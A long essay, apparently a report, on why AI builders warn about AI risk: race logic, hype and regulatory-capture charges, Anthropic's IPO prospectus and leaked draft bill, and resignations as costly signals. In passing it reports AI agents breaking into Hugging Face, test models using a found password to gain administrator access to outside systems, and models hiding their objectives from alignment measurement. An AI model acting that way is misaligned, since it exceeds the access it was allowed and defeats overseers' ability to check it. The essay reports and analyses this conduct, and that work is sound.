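Shared belief can explain why frightened promoters exist. But half of the frightened believers in the example stay away from the technology, and shared belief doesn't explain why the others don't.

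### Seeing the danger first

Builders may also be afraid because they learn things before everyone else. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese article about why leading AI researchers were deserting their companies, reports that Jacob Coxon's job at first felt like any other mathematical research. By the time he left Anthropic, he had seen what the company expected its next models to do, and he was frightened of the models he and his colleagues were about to train.

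In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios quoted him in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), shortly after OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Early knowledge would also explain why someone might start out eager and become afraid only later, when leaving is harder.

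If it were the main explanation, though, people would become more frightened the closer they worked to the newest models. Samuel Marks thought this was true inside Anthropic, where he said senior employees were generally more worried. Surveys of the wider field weakly suggest the opposite. O'Donovan and colleagues found that company researchers were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI. In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more likely than academics to think that others overstated catastrophic risks. Most respondents probably had no access to the leading companies' secret models, so the surveys provide little evidence about what someone like Pachocki knows.

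The employees' statement doesn't settle the matter either. Only 70 of the 1,134 people who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by 28 July left a public comment, so nobody can tell how many had seen something alarming themselves and how many were relying on essays anyone could read.

Huxiu cites New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who already knew that AI was risky when they took their jobs. Some joined because of the risk. Their level of trust in the companies and their leaders later changed.

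Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, argued in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that the people who produce technical knowledge are less certain of it than the people who use it. Engineers who test a missile know about the awkward results and the judgement calls behind the official accuracy figure. A manager who is committed to the missile sees only the figure and tends to trust it. People further away who distrust the whole institution, or who support a rival weapon, are doubtful again. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the laboratory therefore starts high, drops and rises again, and the dip is the trough in the title.

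Berg and his colleagues fit this well. They knew more than almost anyone about joining DNA, but their 1974 letter stressed how little they could predict. An AI researcher who watches a model misbehave in testing may likewise trust it less than a customer who sees only the finished product. O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey supports the idea, but they did not report separate results for people who build AI models and people who only use them, so the survey cannot show whether there is a dip in the middle.

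MacKenzie's certainty trough fits many promoters badly because it describes doubts about whether a technology works as claimed. Drexler was the main producer of knowledge about assemblers and was far more certain of them than the chemists were. Amodei is surer than most of Claude's customers that AI will transform the world. Both men were confident about the technology's power but worried about controlling it, and a single scale of certainty can't represent that combination. The trough better explains why an engineer might distrust a safety test than why anyone expects the end of the world.

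### Better us than them

Altman wrote in 2015 that someone other than Google should build superhuman AI first, much as Szilard had reasoned about Germany in 1939. According to Huxiu, OpenAI and Anthropic have both justified moving fast by pointing to competitors they consider more dangerous. Unlike shared belief or early knowledge, this argument gives a frightened person a reason to build. It holds that a careful builder is better than a careless one, and it needs three premises:

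- Somebody will build the technology anyway.
- The careful builder will stay careful.
- Joining the race will not speed it up.

Some made-up numbers show how much depends on each premise. Suppose a careless company would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it finished first, and a careful one would have a 10% chance. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it joins and has an even chance of finishing first, the risk falls to 15%. But if competition makes the careful company cut corners until its own risk is 18%, joining reduces the overall risk only to 19%. If the competition also leaves both companies less time, adding two percentage points to each one's risk, the total rises to 21%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. If nobody else would have built the technology, the risk without the careful company would have been zero.

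People who sincerely hold the race argument should be willing to slow down if their rivals do, and should prefer rules that bind everyone. Altman and Elon Musk behaved roughly this way when they agreed with Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown. Most of the atomic physicists did not. Hardly anyone except Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when the German threat faded, which suggests that people may stay in a race for different reasons than they had for joining it.

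Some people build a technology they fear because they think somebody will build it anyway. Biologists around the world observed the halt of 1974, so people can sometimes stop a technology for a while. AI is harder to stop because companies and governments expect so much from it. But the people who say this are also building AI, and the more of them believe it, the harder AI becomes to stop. Coxon told TIME that there was an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among his colleagues, who had accepted the race and tried to make their own part of it as safe as they could.

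Even if somebody will build the technology, finishing first may not help much. Hatz describes an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. Ord thinks that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, a leading AI project would leak its main ideas and its rivals would stay close behind. The winner would then have very little time for safety research, which was supposed to be the reason for finishing first.

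Competition may make a careful builder less careful. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that competition "pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety" because falling behind is too damaging. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

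People can build a technology they fear without having bad intentions. According to a software engineer's blog post, *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), Coxon joined Anthropic mainly because of its reputation for safety, and still thought its safety work was sincere when he left. Anthropic dropped its central safety promise because of its competitors, but it later withheld Claude Mythos and paused some of its training. It still seems to be trying to be careful, but competition has clearly affected how careful it is.

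Executives at both companies have denied that safety and progress necessarily conflict. According to Fortune (2026), they argue that stronger models also follow users' intentions better most of the time, and they hope such models will work out how to make later ones safe. If they are right, a company could race and be careful at once. But Fortune also notes that a stronger model can do more damage when it does go wrong. The executives' hope also depends on people trusting a model's safety research before they know how to make that model safe.

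Spending more on safety might even increase the overall risk. Hatz reports a mathematical model by Stafford and colleagues in which safety work can do this by encouraging companies to release less mature systems sooner. In the model, the danger is particularly high when rivals are closely matched. Although the model cannot establish how companies actually behave, it shows that being the most safety-conscious competitor does not necessarily make the race safer.

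**Joining will not speed it up.** The history of AI casts the most doubt on this premise. OpenAI began as an alternative to Google, and Anthropic as an alternative to OpenAI, so each new careful company gave the existing ones another competitor. Anthropic evidently saw the problem when it briefly delayed releasing the first Claude. Nobody can know how fast AI would have advanced without these companies, but they would need to have slowed the others down, or made them much more careful, to make up for the extra competition.

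### Bengio asks researchers to leave

On 23 September 2026, Yoshua Bengio spoke at the same UN Security Council meeting as Altman and Amodei. He complained that AI companies admitted the risk of catastrophe but offered no convincing technical solutions and said they were "locked in a race" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Two weeks later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked the researchers he had trained, and those who had learned from his work, to think honestly about whether they wanted to take part.

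Bengio rejected both the argument that America must beat China and each company's belief that it alone would use AI morally. He thought neither country and none of the companies was prepared to build AI safely. If so, the difference between a careful company and a careless one may be too small to justify joining the race. He also argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He wrote that the chief executives did not act like people who "truly believe they have a choice".

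One argument for staying is that if a company's most worried employees leave, the least worried will run it. Bengio accepted that there were real reasons to stay, since insiders have much more information and many more resources than the public. Whether they should stay depends on whether they can change anything. Huxiu reports complaints that leaders listened attentively and promised to change, but then did nothing. Those complaints come from people who left, and people who got their way would have had less reason to leave, so the complaints probably make the companies look less responsive than they are.

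Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, a Montreal non-profit he founded in 2025 to try to build AI that will not scheme and will obey human safety instructions. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it around the time of his appeal, but he wrote that it also needed time and people. He described it as running its own race, to avoid losing control of AI. He has not entirely given up the idea of the careful builder, because he thinks an organisation without shareholders or a product to ship can stay careful. That is more likely to work than trusting a company to resist its investors, but OpenAI also began as a non-profit.

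### Conscience

Inventors may warn because they feel responsible for what they have made. Two-thirds of the AI researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues agreed that creators of AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. But when researchers were asked what worried them most, nearly a quarter of the answers were about how other people might use or misuse AI. A researcher who mainly fears bad users can believe the technology is dangerous without feeling guilty about making it.

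If conscience drives the warnings, we would expect the warners to change what they do in their own work, even when doing so hurts them. Berg did this when he postponed his SV40 experiment, and so did Benton and Coxon when they left Anthropic. Bengio changed direction too, but only after decades of building the methods he now worries about. He writes that he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm, and that he continued by "believing what I needed to believe". He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a solution in time. After ChatGPT came out, he could no longer believe this, and he thought about what might happen to his children and grandchildren.

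Bengio's account suggests that conscience can lead people to deny a danger as well as warn about it, because someone who would feel terrible about having caused harm has a strong motive to believe there is none. Conscience alone therefore can't predict whether a worried inventor will speak up. It explains warnings better once the evidence is too strong to ignore.

Critics also object that conscience can become an excuse for continuing the work, because people who have warned everyone may feel they have done their duty. Huxiu calls the companies' version of this a moral debt, in which they take risks now and promise to do good later. The companies say they need influence to make AI safe, and they get influence by building more powerful AI, so they can always postpone the promised good until after the next model.

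Anthropic has invited religious thinkers to discuss the morals of its models, but according to Huxiu, it would not tell them how their advice affected its decisions. One guest wondered whether the company just wanted a religious endorsement. The company may have been sincere, but even sincere consultation can make people feel better about a decision they have already made.

Antonin thinks good engineers should refuse to do harmful work, and compares Coxon to the Facebook employee who exposed internal research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. This rule is too simple if an engineer who stays makes the product safer. Evan Hubinger thinks Anthropic is "not clearly on track" to solve the problem of aligning a superintelligence, but he stays to work on it. Whether he is right to stay depends on whether his research succeeds or mainly makes Claude easier to sell, in which case he will have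 helped to build what he fears.

Outsiders cannot know anyone's private motives, but they can ask what would make a person or a company stop. OpenAI had a partial answer when it halted some of its training in August 2026, because its own rules already defined a critical level of danger.

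## What do promoters gain by warning, and is the charge of hype fair?

Many critics say AI executives talk about extinction because it benefits their companies. Some say it advertises the product, because a machine that could kill everyone must be very capable. Others call it lobbying, because a frightened government may pass rules that burden a company's rivals, or settle for mild ones that the company drafted. Critics also say it diverts attention from harm that AI is already doing. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made this last complaint in a September 2026 Associated Press article carried by ABC News.

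The charges of advertising and lobbying need different kinds of evidence. A warning can work as an advertisement even if the person giving it is terrified and has never thought about sales. Lobbying is deliberate, and it leaves drafts and testimony that anyone can compare with the promoter's speeches.

### Danger as advertising

In April 2026 Sam Altman accused Anthropic of using fear to market Claude Mythos, which it was offering only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding software flaws. Altman told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that this was "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then offering to sell them "a bomb shelter for $100 million" (Shopifreaks, *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos*, 2026).

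The joke is good, but Altman was poorly placed to make it, because his own company had withheld GPT-2 in 2019, and five months after the podcast he agreed with Dario Amodei that the whole industry should slow down. The danger he compared to a bomb was also real enough, since software companies could check the flaws that Mythos found. Still, the first organisations to get the model from Anthropic included some of the world's richest software companies, and the flaws it found were an excellent demonstration for them.

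The Associated Press reported in September that the companies' warnings could win them public favour, a say in their own safety rules, and money from share sales that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing. It also reported that the companies had seen Jacob Coxon's resignation as a chance to show off their safety work and present themselves as the cautious leaders of the market. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, replied that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and that people want to know AI is being developed safely.

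Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, made the most careful version of the charge in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He accepts that the risks may be real, but argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. If AI can do that, he wrote, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf."

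Serazio's own research gives a reason to doubt that companies sell software this way, though. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. The commercials show AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. He thinks they make AI seem acceptable while the doom talk makes it seem strong. He may be right, but the companies leave the frightening claims out of the advertising they pay for. Jensen Huang has also sold an enormous number of chips while calling the extinction talk nonsense, so a company can persuade people that AI is powerful without frightening them.

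### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, described part of this in February 2021, before ChatGPT existed. His essay *You're Doing It Wrong* used the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a promoter's inflated claims and turns them into fears. Suppose a company boasts that its software can predict and steer what people do. A critic repeats the boast and warns that it means the end of free will, but never asks whether the software works. One of Vinsel's examples was *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary in which former technology executives describe their old employers' power over people's minds.

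Vinsel aimed the essay at critics as well as sellers, and many of those critics were fellow academics. A professor who predicts a dramatic future can get grants, readers and invitations to speak, and has little reason to check whether the product is mediocre. The seller benefits too, because someone with no obvious stake is vouching for the product's power. Vinsel borrowed the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have.

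People now accuse Altman and Amodei of what Vinsel called "criti-hype", but the term doesn't quite fit them, because they make the large claims themselves as well as fearing that those claims will come true. It better fits some of their opponents, such as a campaigner who has never used the models but treats a company's forecast of superintelligence as settled in order to demand a ban.

The charge of hype holds only if the claims are inflated, and some claims about AI's power have turned out to be true. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that four of Anthropic's models got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed the settings and looked at somebody's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were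 pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Critics who repeat this are reporting an incident, but Vinsel's complaint still applies if they repeat the forecast that AI may kill everyone within ten years without asking what it is based on.

### What Anthropic told its investors

The share sales made the charge that the warnings were advertising much more persuasive. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had sent a confidential draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, had also filed confidentially. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October.

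A prospectus is a useful check on the speeches because a company writes it for people deciding whether to buy, who can sue if it misleads them. In Anthropic's prospectus, risks fill 93 of the 335 pages. By Mills's count, that section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for the risk section of the prospectus Meta filed when it went public.

The length of Anthropic's risk disclosure proves little. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose an extensive set of risks. Lawyers would rather include too much than leave something out.

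The wording in Anthropic's S-1 is less common. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and its admission that people inside Anthropic share this concern. Anthropic also told investors that its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research. It said it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they have become better at hiding their objectives. It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident.

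Before Anthropic filed its S-1, the website The State of AI predicted that the lawyers would describe extinction as a more familiar kind of business risk. It pointed out that Anthropic would be in trouble if it played the danger down, because that would contradict Evan Hubinger's public estimate of the chance of extinction. Anthropic did use the word "existential", but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found on a close reading that it did so only briefly and treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. He thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal business.

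Anthropic said little about extinction in its IPO prospectus, which would be an odd choice if its executives believed that the threat attracts investors. Lawyers may have toned the language down, and investors had already heard the speeches, so the prospectus is only moderate evidence against the charge that the warnings are advertising. It does suggest that, with a great deal of money at stake, the company preferred other ways of sounding powerful. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that the company held out the possibility of an age of miracles.

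Mowshowitz also found support for the critics in Anthropic's business plan. By his reading, the core of the plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark had published a long warning for Anthropic about AI building better AI. The company was describing the same development to the public as a danger and to investors as its way to grow. Both descriptions can be honest, but the June warning was also about the company's business plan.

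Warning also creates a legal risk, which people who dismiss the warnings as advertising usually overlook. Chakravorti points to a line in which Anthropic tells investors that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". If one of Anthropic's models does serious damage, the victims' lawyers will be able to quote the chief executive's warnings as evidence that he foresaw it.

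Investors were not put off. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the range it had indicated, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion. It raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised by going public. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported that the shares opened 34% above that price the next day but had lost more than half of the gain by the afternoon.

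Investors had more ordinary reasons to buy Anthropic's shares than its warnings of doom. Mowshowitz gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, and describes that as disappointing. A company growing that fast would have found buyers even if its chief executive had never mentioned extinction. The sale shows that the warnings did no great harm to the share price, but it doesn't show that they raised it.

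### Who gains from regulation

Altman's request in 2023 that the government license the most powerful models made some economists and investors suspicious, because businesses have a long history of asking for rules that suit them. George Stigler, a Chicago economist, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation and that the rules mainly benefit the industry. He reasoned that a few companies with a great deal at stake can organise, while their customers each lose a little and hardly notice. Economists call this regulatory capture. One of Stigler's examples was the board that regulated American airlines, which had not let a new company onto the main routes since the board was created in 1938.

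Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 why such rules often have respectable supporters. His example was the laws in the American South that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported them because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors were closed that day. Politicians could accept the bootleggers' help and use the Baptists' arguments to justify the laws.

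A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained this in their 1983 paper *Raising Rivals' Costs*. Suppose a new safety test adds $1 per customer to a large company's costs and $5 to a small rival's, because the rival has fewer customers to spread the bill over. If the price then rises by $3, the large company makes $2 more per customer and the small one makes $2 less.

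The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in June 2023, in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called the people who sincerely fear AI Baptists, and the executives who would make more money if regulation shielded them from competitors bootleggers. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so he also had a financial interest. Amodei is hard to place in either group, because he warns about AI as the Baptists do and runs one of the companies that such regulation would shield.

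David Sacks, another venture capitalist, made the accusation in October 2025, when he was President Trump's adviser on AI. He wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied within days that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so hurting them would make no sense. He also pointed out that SB 53, the Californian safety law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

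That is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted to crush small companies, but a weaker one to the charge that it wanted rules it could easily follow. SB 53 mainly required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Anthropic was already publishing its plans. Sacks had not changed his mind a year later, when he blamed calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". This time Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years, which was true but doesn't rule out self-interest.

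### What the companies lobbied for

The companies mostly haven't supported heavy regulation when legislators proposed it, as they should have if they wanted it to keep rivals out. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI law while Altman was touring the world asking for oversight. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophe. In May 2025 Altman, who had once asked the Senate to require licences, told senators that making companies get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous".

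Anthropic's record is more favourable to regulation, but it has also tried to soften bills. It objected to SB 1047 because the bill would have let the state act against a company before any harm occurred. After the legislature amended the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, without quite endorsing it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects complaints that the company opposed independent agencies and mandatory safety plans while appearing to support strong oversight. It also accuses Clark of falsely claiming that New York's AI safety bill would harm small companies. Committed critics wrote the post, but Anthropic's objection to enforcement before harm is on the public record.

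This is hard to reconcile with the theory of raising rivals' costs. A company that expected to profit from strict rules would not spend money trying to weaken them. It fits better with another kind of lobbying, in which companies accept that some law is coming and try to keep it mild. The biologists at Asilomar also wrote their own rules partly with legislators in mind.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and test the leading companies' models. The companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger of a kind listed in the draft would have 72 hours to report it.

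Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that officials would have to prove the danger to a court. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

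Anthropic took the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people more or less from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that a company must plan for and disclose. Anthropic's draft instead used them to decide when the government may step in, and added that the danger must be imminent. Officials would therefore have to wait until they could show that a disaster of that size was about to happen.

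Safety advocates were "viscerally angry", in a phrase that Stanciuc quotes. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that was already before Congress. Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI newsletter Transformer, thought the draft might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. He also feared that Congress would pass a weak law and then not return to the subject for years.

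Anthropic said the draft put into legal language the "sensible policies" it had promoted since June. Anthony Cimino, who runs its dealings with the federal government, said congressional offices had asked what those ideas would look like as a bill. He said the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because Amodei's proposals for slowing down were too new to turn into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that everyone in Washington takes a circulated bill as what its sponsor is asking for. A company that opens with a weak demand can expect to end up with something weaker. Anthropic agreed to rewrite the section on state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough".

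The draft does not contradict what Anthropic had said in public. In September its head of public policy had asked for a law that required testing and let the government block unsafe models, and the draft did both. She had not mentioned how hard blocking a model would be. Amodei had also said that the government should treat advanced models like aircraft, which can't carry passengers until the maker satisfies the regulator. The draft instead put the burden on the regulator, which would have had to satisfy a judge to block a model.

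Stigler's theory fits this bill rather well. Anthropic, which expected to be regulated, wrote the rules, let itself choose and pay its inspectors, and set a high threshold for stopping its products. It had a recent reason to want that threshold, since the government had made it suspend two models that summer. Raising rivals' costs does not explain the bill, because the clauses that angered people would have helped OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic. Yandle's alliance also broke down. Baptists are supposed to support the bootleggers' law, but here they read it and objected, which is partly why Anthropic had to start rewriting it.

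The two main groups of critics accuse Anthropic of opposite things. Sacks thinks the company uses fear to get rules that are too strict, while Hashim thinks it raises fears and then asks for rules that are too weak. The draft supports Hashim's view and is the best evidence so far that the warnings and the company's interests were influencing each other. It doesn't show that the fear is fake, because people who believe in a danger may still want to be the ones who decide how to respond.

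### The defence

Defenders of the executives often point out that the warnings are older than the companies. Shane Legg wrote about the danger two years before he founded DeepMind. In 2016 Amodei, then at Google, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems might cause accidents, nearly five years before Anthropic existed. Altman's case is weaker, because he proposed a new laboratory to Elon Musk three months after publishing his warning. Early warnings show that these people did not make up the idea to sell a product they already had, but not why a company repeats it at a particular time, such as the month before it publishes a prospectus.

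People with no AI product to sell share the fear, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the academics who wrote most of the Swedish newspaper warnings, so it is very unlikely to be only a marketing campaign. Vinsel would say that academics have careers to advance, but extra speaking invitations are a small motive compared with a stake in a $1.5 trillion company.

The private evidence is harder for the critics to explain. When courts and reporters obtained the tobacco and oil companies' internal papers, they found managers who believed one thing and told the public another. The private emails produced in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, by contrast, contain the same fears as the speeches. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote to Musk and Altman that the company's goal was partly to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". And if Coxon was right that senior people at the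 companies are more frightened in private, they have been toning down their public warnings, which would be odd if they were trying to create hype.

Some employees have also been willing to give up money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. He believed that refusing would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after it became public, so he lost nothing.

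### What a resignation is worth as evidence

Economists call what Kokotajlo did a costly signal, an act that supports a claim because someone who did not believe the claim would be unlikely to make the same sacrifice. A sacrifice that liars would make as readily as honest people would not support the claim.

Suppose 1,000 people at AI companies say they fear the technology. Half of them mean it, and half say it because it helps their careers. A journalist asks them all for an interview about the danger. 80% of the sincere people and 60% of the insincere people agree, since an interview requires little sacrifice and is flattering. Over the following year, 5% of the sincere people and 0.2% of the insincere people resign in protest.

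| What they do | Sincere (of 500) | Insincere (of 500) | Share who are sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give an interview | 400 | 300 | 57% |
| Resign in protest | 25 | 1 | 96% |
| Stay in the job | 475 | 499 | 49% |

Someone who thinks a speaker is 50% likely to be sincere should raise that estimate to only 57% after hearing the interview, but to 96% after a resignation. These figures come from multiplying the starting odds by the ratio of how common each act is among sincere speakers to how common it is among insincere ones. That ratio is 80 divided by 60, or about 1.3, for the interview and 5 divided by 0.2, or 25, for the resignation.

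The last row matters for people like Hubinger, who said he was afraid and kept his job. Even sincere people rarely resign, so staying is very weak evidence of bad faith.

How much a resignation proves also depends on what the listener already believed. A sceptic who thought only one in ten of these people was sincere would raise that estimate to 13% after an interview and to 74% after a resignation. The result is also sensitive to the 0.2% of insincere people who resign this way, which is the figure we know least about. Some people leave because they are tired or have a better offer, then cite safety because it sounds more dignified. If 2% of the insincere people did this, there would be ten of them alongside the 25 sincere ones, and the chance that a person who resigned was sincere would fall from 96% to 71%. Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI is therefore weaker evidence than it first looks,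 because he had a job at Anthropic within the month. Coxon's departure is a better signal because he left before he would have owned any Anthropic shares, though he kept his shares in OpenAI.

The same test works for companies. They give up little by making speeches to the United Nations. Anthropic lost some sales by withholding Mythos but got a lot of attention, so an insincere company might have done the same. OpenAI's pause in training was probably expensive, but the company has not said how much it cost. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, so the promise doesn't bind it until then.

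Anthropic's most expensive decision was refusing to give the American government the right to use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass surveillance at home and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of War then labelled the company a security risk, and Nolan reports that the two sides were still in court in October. An insincere company would probably have taken the contract, so the refusal is evidence that Anthropic means what it says about surveillance and weapons. But a company could care about both without expecting human extinction.

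Anyone who credits a company for such sacrifices also has to count the ones it avoided. Asking for a strict law would have been a sacrifice that made Anthropic's warnings more credible, but in the leaked draft it asked for a more lenient one.

### Sincere warnings that still sell

A person can give up a fortune for a false belief. The 96% in the example is the chance that someone who resigns believes in the danger, not the chance that the danger exists. James Watson meant what he signed in 1974, but soon afterwards he was calling himself a jackass for signing it. To find out whether AI could kill everyone, people have to examine the models and the arguments rather than employees' finances.

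People use the word "hype" for both insincerity and exaggeration. When they accuse a person of hype, they usually mean that the person doesn't believe what they are saying, and for the best-known AI warners the evidence is mostly against that. A claim can also be called hype because it is exaggerated, and honest people can easily exaggerate.

A sincere warning can still work as an advertisement. Coxon wrote that his was "not a marketing stunt", and he had given up enough to make it that most people should believe him. Serazio replied that the doom talk is part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". An investor who believed Coxon's posts would have learned that the people building AI expected it to become powerful enough to end the world within a few years, and ten weeks later could buy shares in the company Coxon had left.

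## Did insiders' warnings push other risks out of view?

In the spring of 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to produce an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The report wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the American military quickly prepared to intercept it by force. CNN revealed the incident on 18 September, ten days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI might kill everyone. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) complained that the technology industry, politicians and the press were too "transfixed" by rogue AI to ask what the Defense Department was doing with it.

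Critics have said since 2023 that warnings of extinction distract people from harm that AI is already doing. This could mean that people who hear the warnings worry less about biased software or lost jobs, which researchers can test by showing the warnings to some people and not others. It could also mean that journalists and legislators neglect other risks in favor of extinction. Testing that requires counting articles and bills from before and after the warnings. Or it could mean that funders pay for research on future catastrophes instead of present harms, which would take several years of grant records to test.

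Each version of the claim is true only if the other risks received less attention than they would have without the warnings. Frequent talk about extinction doesn't prove this, because that talk may have replaced news about something other than AI.

### The complaint about military AI

In September 2026, Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, complained that talk of extinction was diverting attention from present dangers. Her main example was military AI. "These systems are already used to kill people," she said in an article that ABC News carried. She thought the companies found extinction a more comfortable subject than war, mass surveillance, hacking incidents or the environmental effects of data centres.

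Shoker had explained her concern about military AI that February in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, when Anthropic was fighting the Department of War over how the department could use Claude. She recalled that OpenAI banned all military use when she joined in 2021. The company replaced the ban with vaguer wording in 2024. By early 2026 the US military was using OpenAI's open models in a trial of drone swarms. OpenAI said the trial would have to comply with its policy, but Shoker could not tell whether it did, because that depended on whether software that converts spoken orders into digital ones counts as part of the weapon. She thinks companies keep these policies vague so that their executives can change their minds.

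Other critics complained about different omissions. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found it suspicious that the executives spoke up just as opposition to data centres and classroom AI was growing. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said in an interview that November with Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but that it was "stealing all the attention" from questions such as how to keep AI from replacing workers. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote that the constant focus on extinction had made existing harms worse.

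These critics may be right about what people were discussing in September, but none of them shows that other subjects would have received more attention if there had been fewer warnings that month. Shoker herself gives other reasons why military AI gets little scrutiny: armed forces keep secrets, war zones are hard to report on, and nobody fully understands how language models work. These obstacles would exist even if executives had never mentioned extinction.

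Some insiders have also spoken publicly about military uses. Anthropic, for example, refused to allow fully autonomous weapons. Shoker was unimpressed, because American policy already required human judgement over such weapons and Dario Amodei objected partly because the models were not reliable enough yet. But the dispute did get people talking about the subject. Sarah Yager, who had recently become OpenAI's human rights lead, said that what the military could do with AI "keeps me up at night" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead*).

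The case of the Chinese ship also shows that present and future dangers can overlap. Biddle thought the ship deserved attention because a war between nuclear powers could kill everyone, so his argument was also about extinction.

### Five headlines

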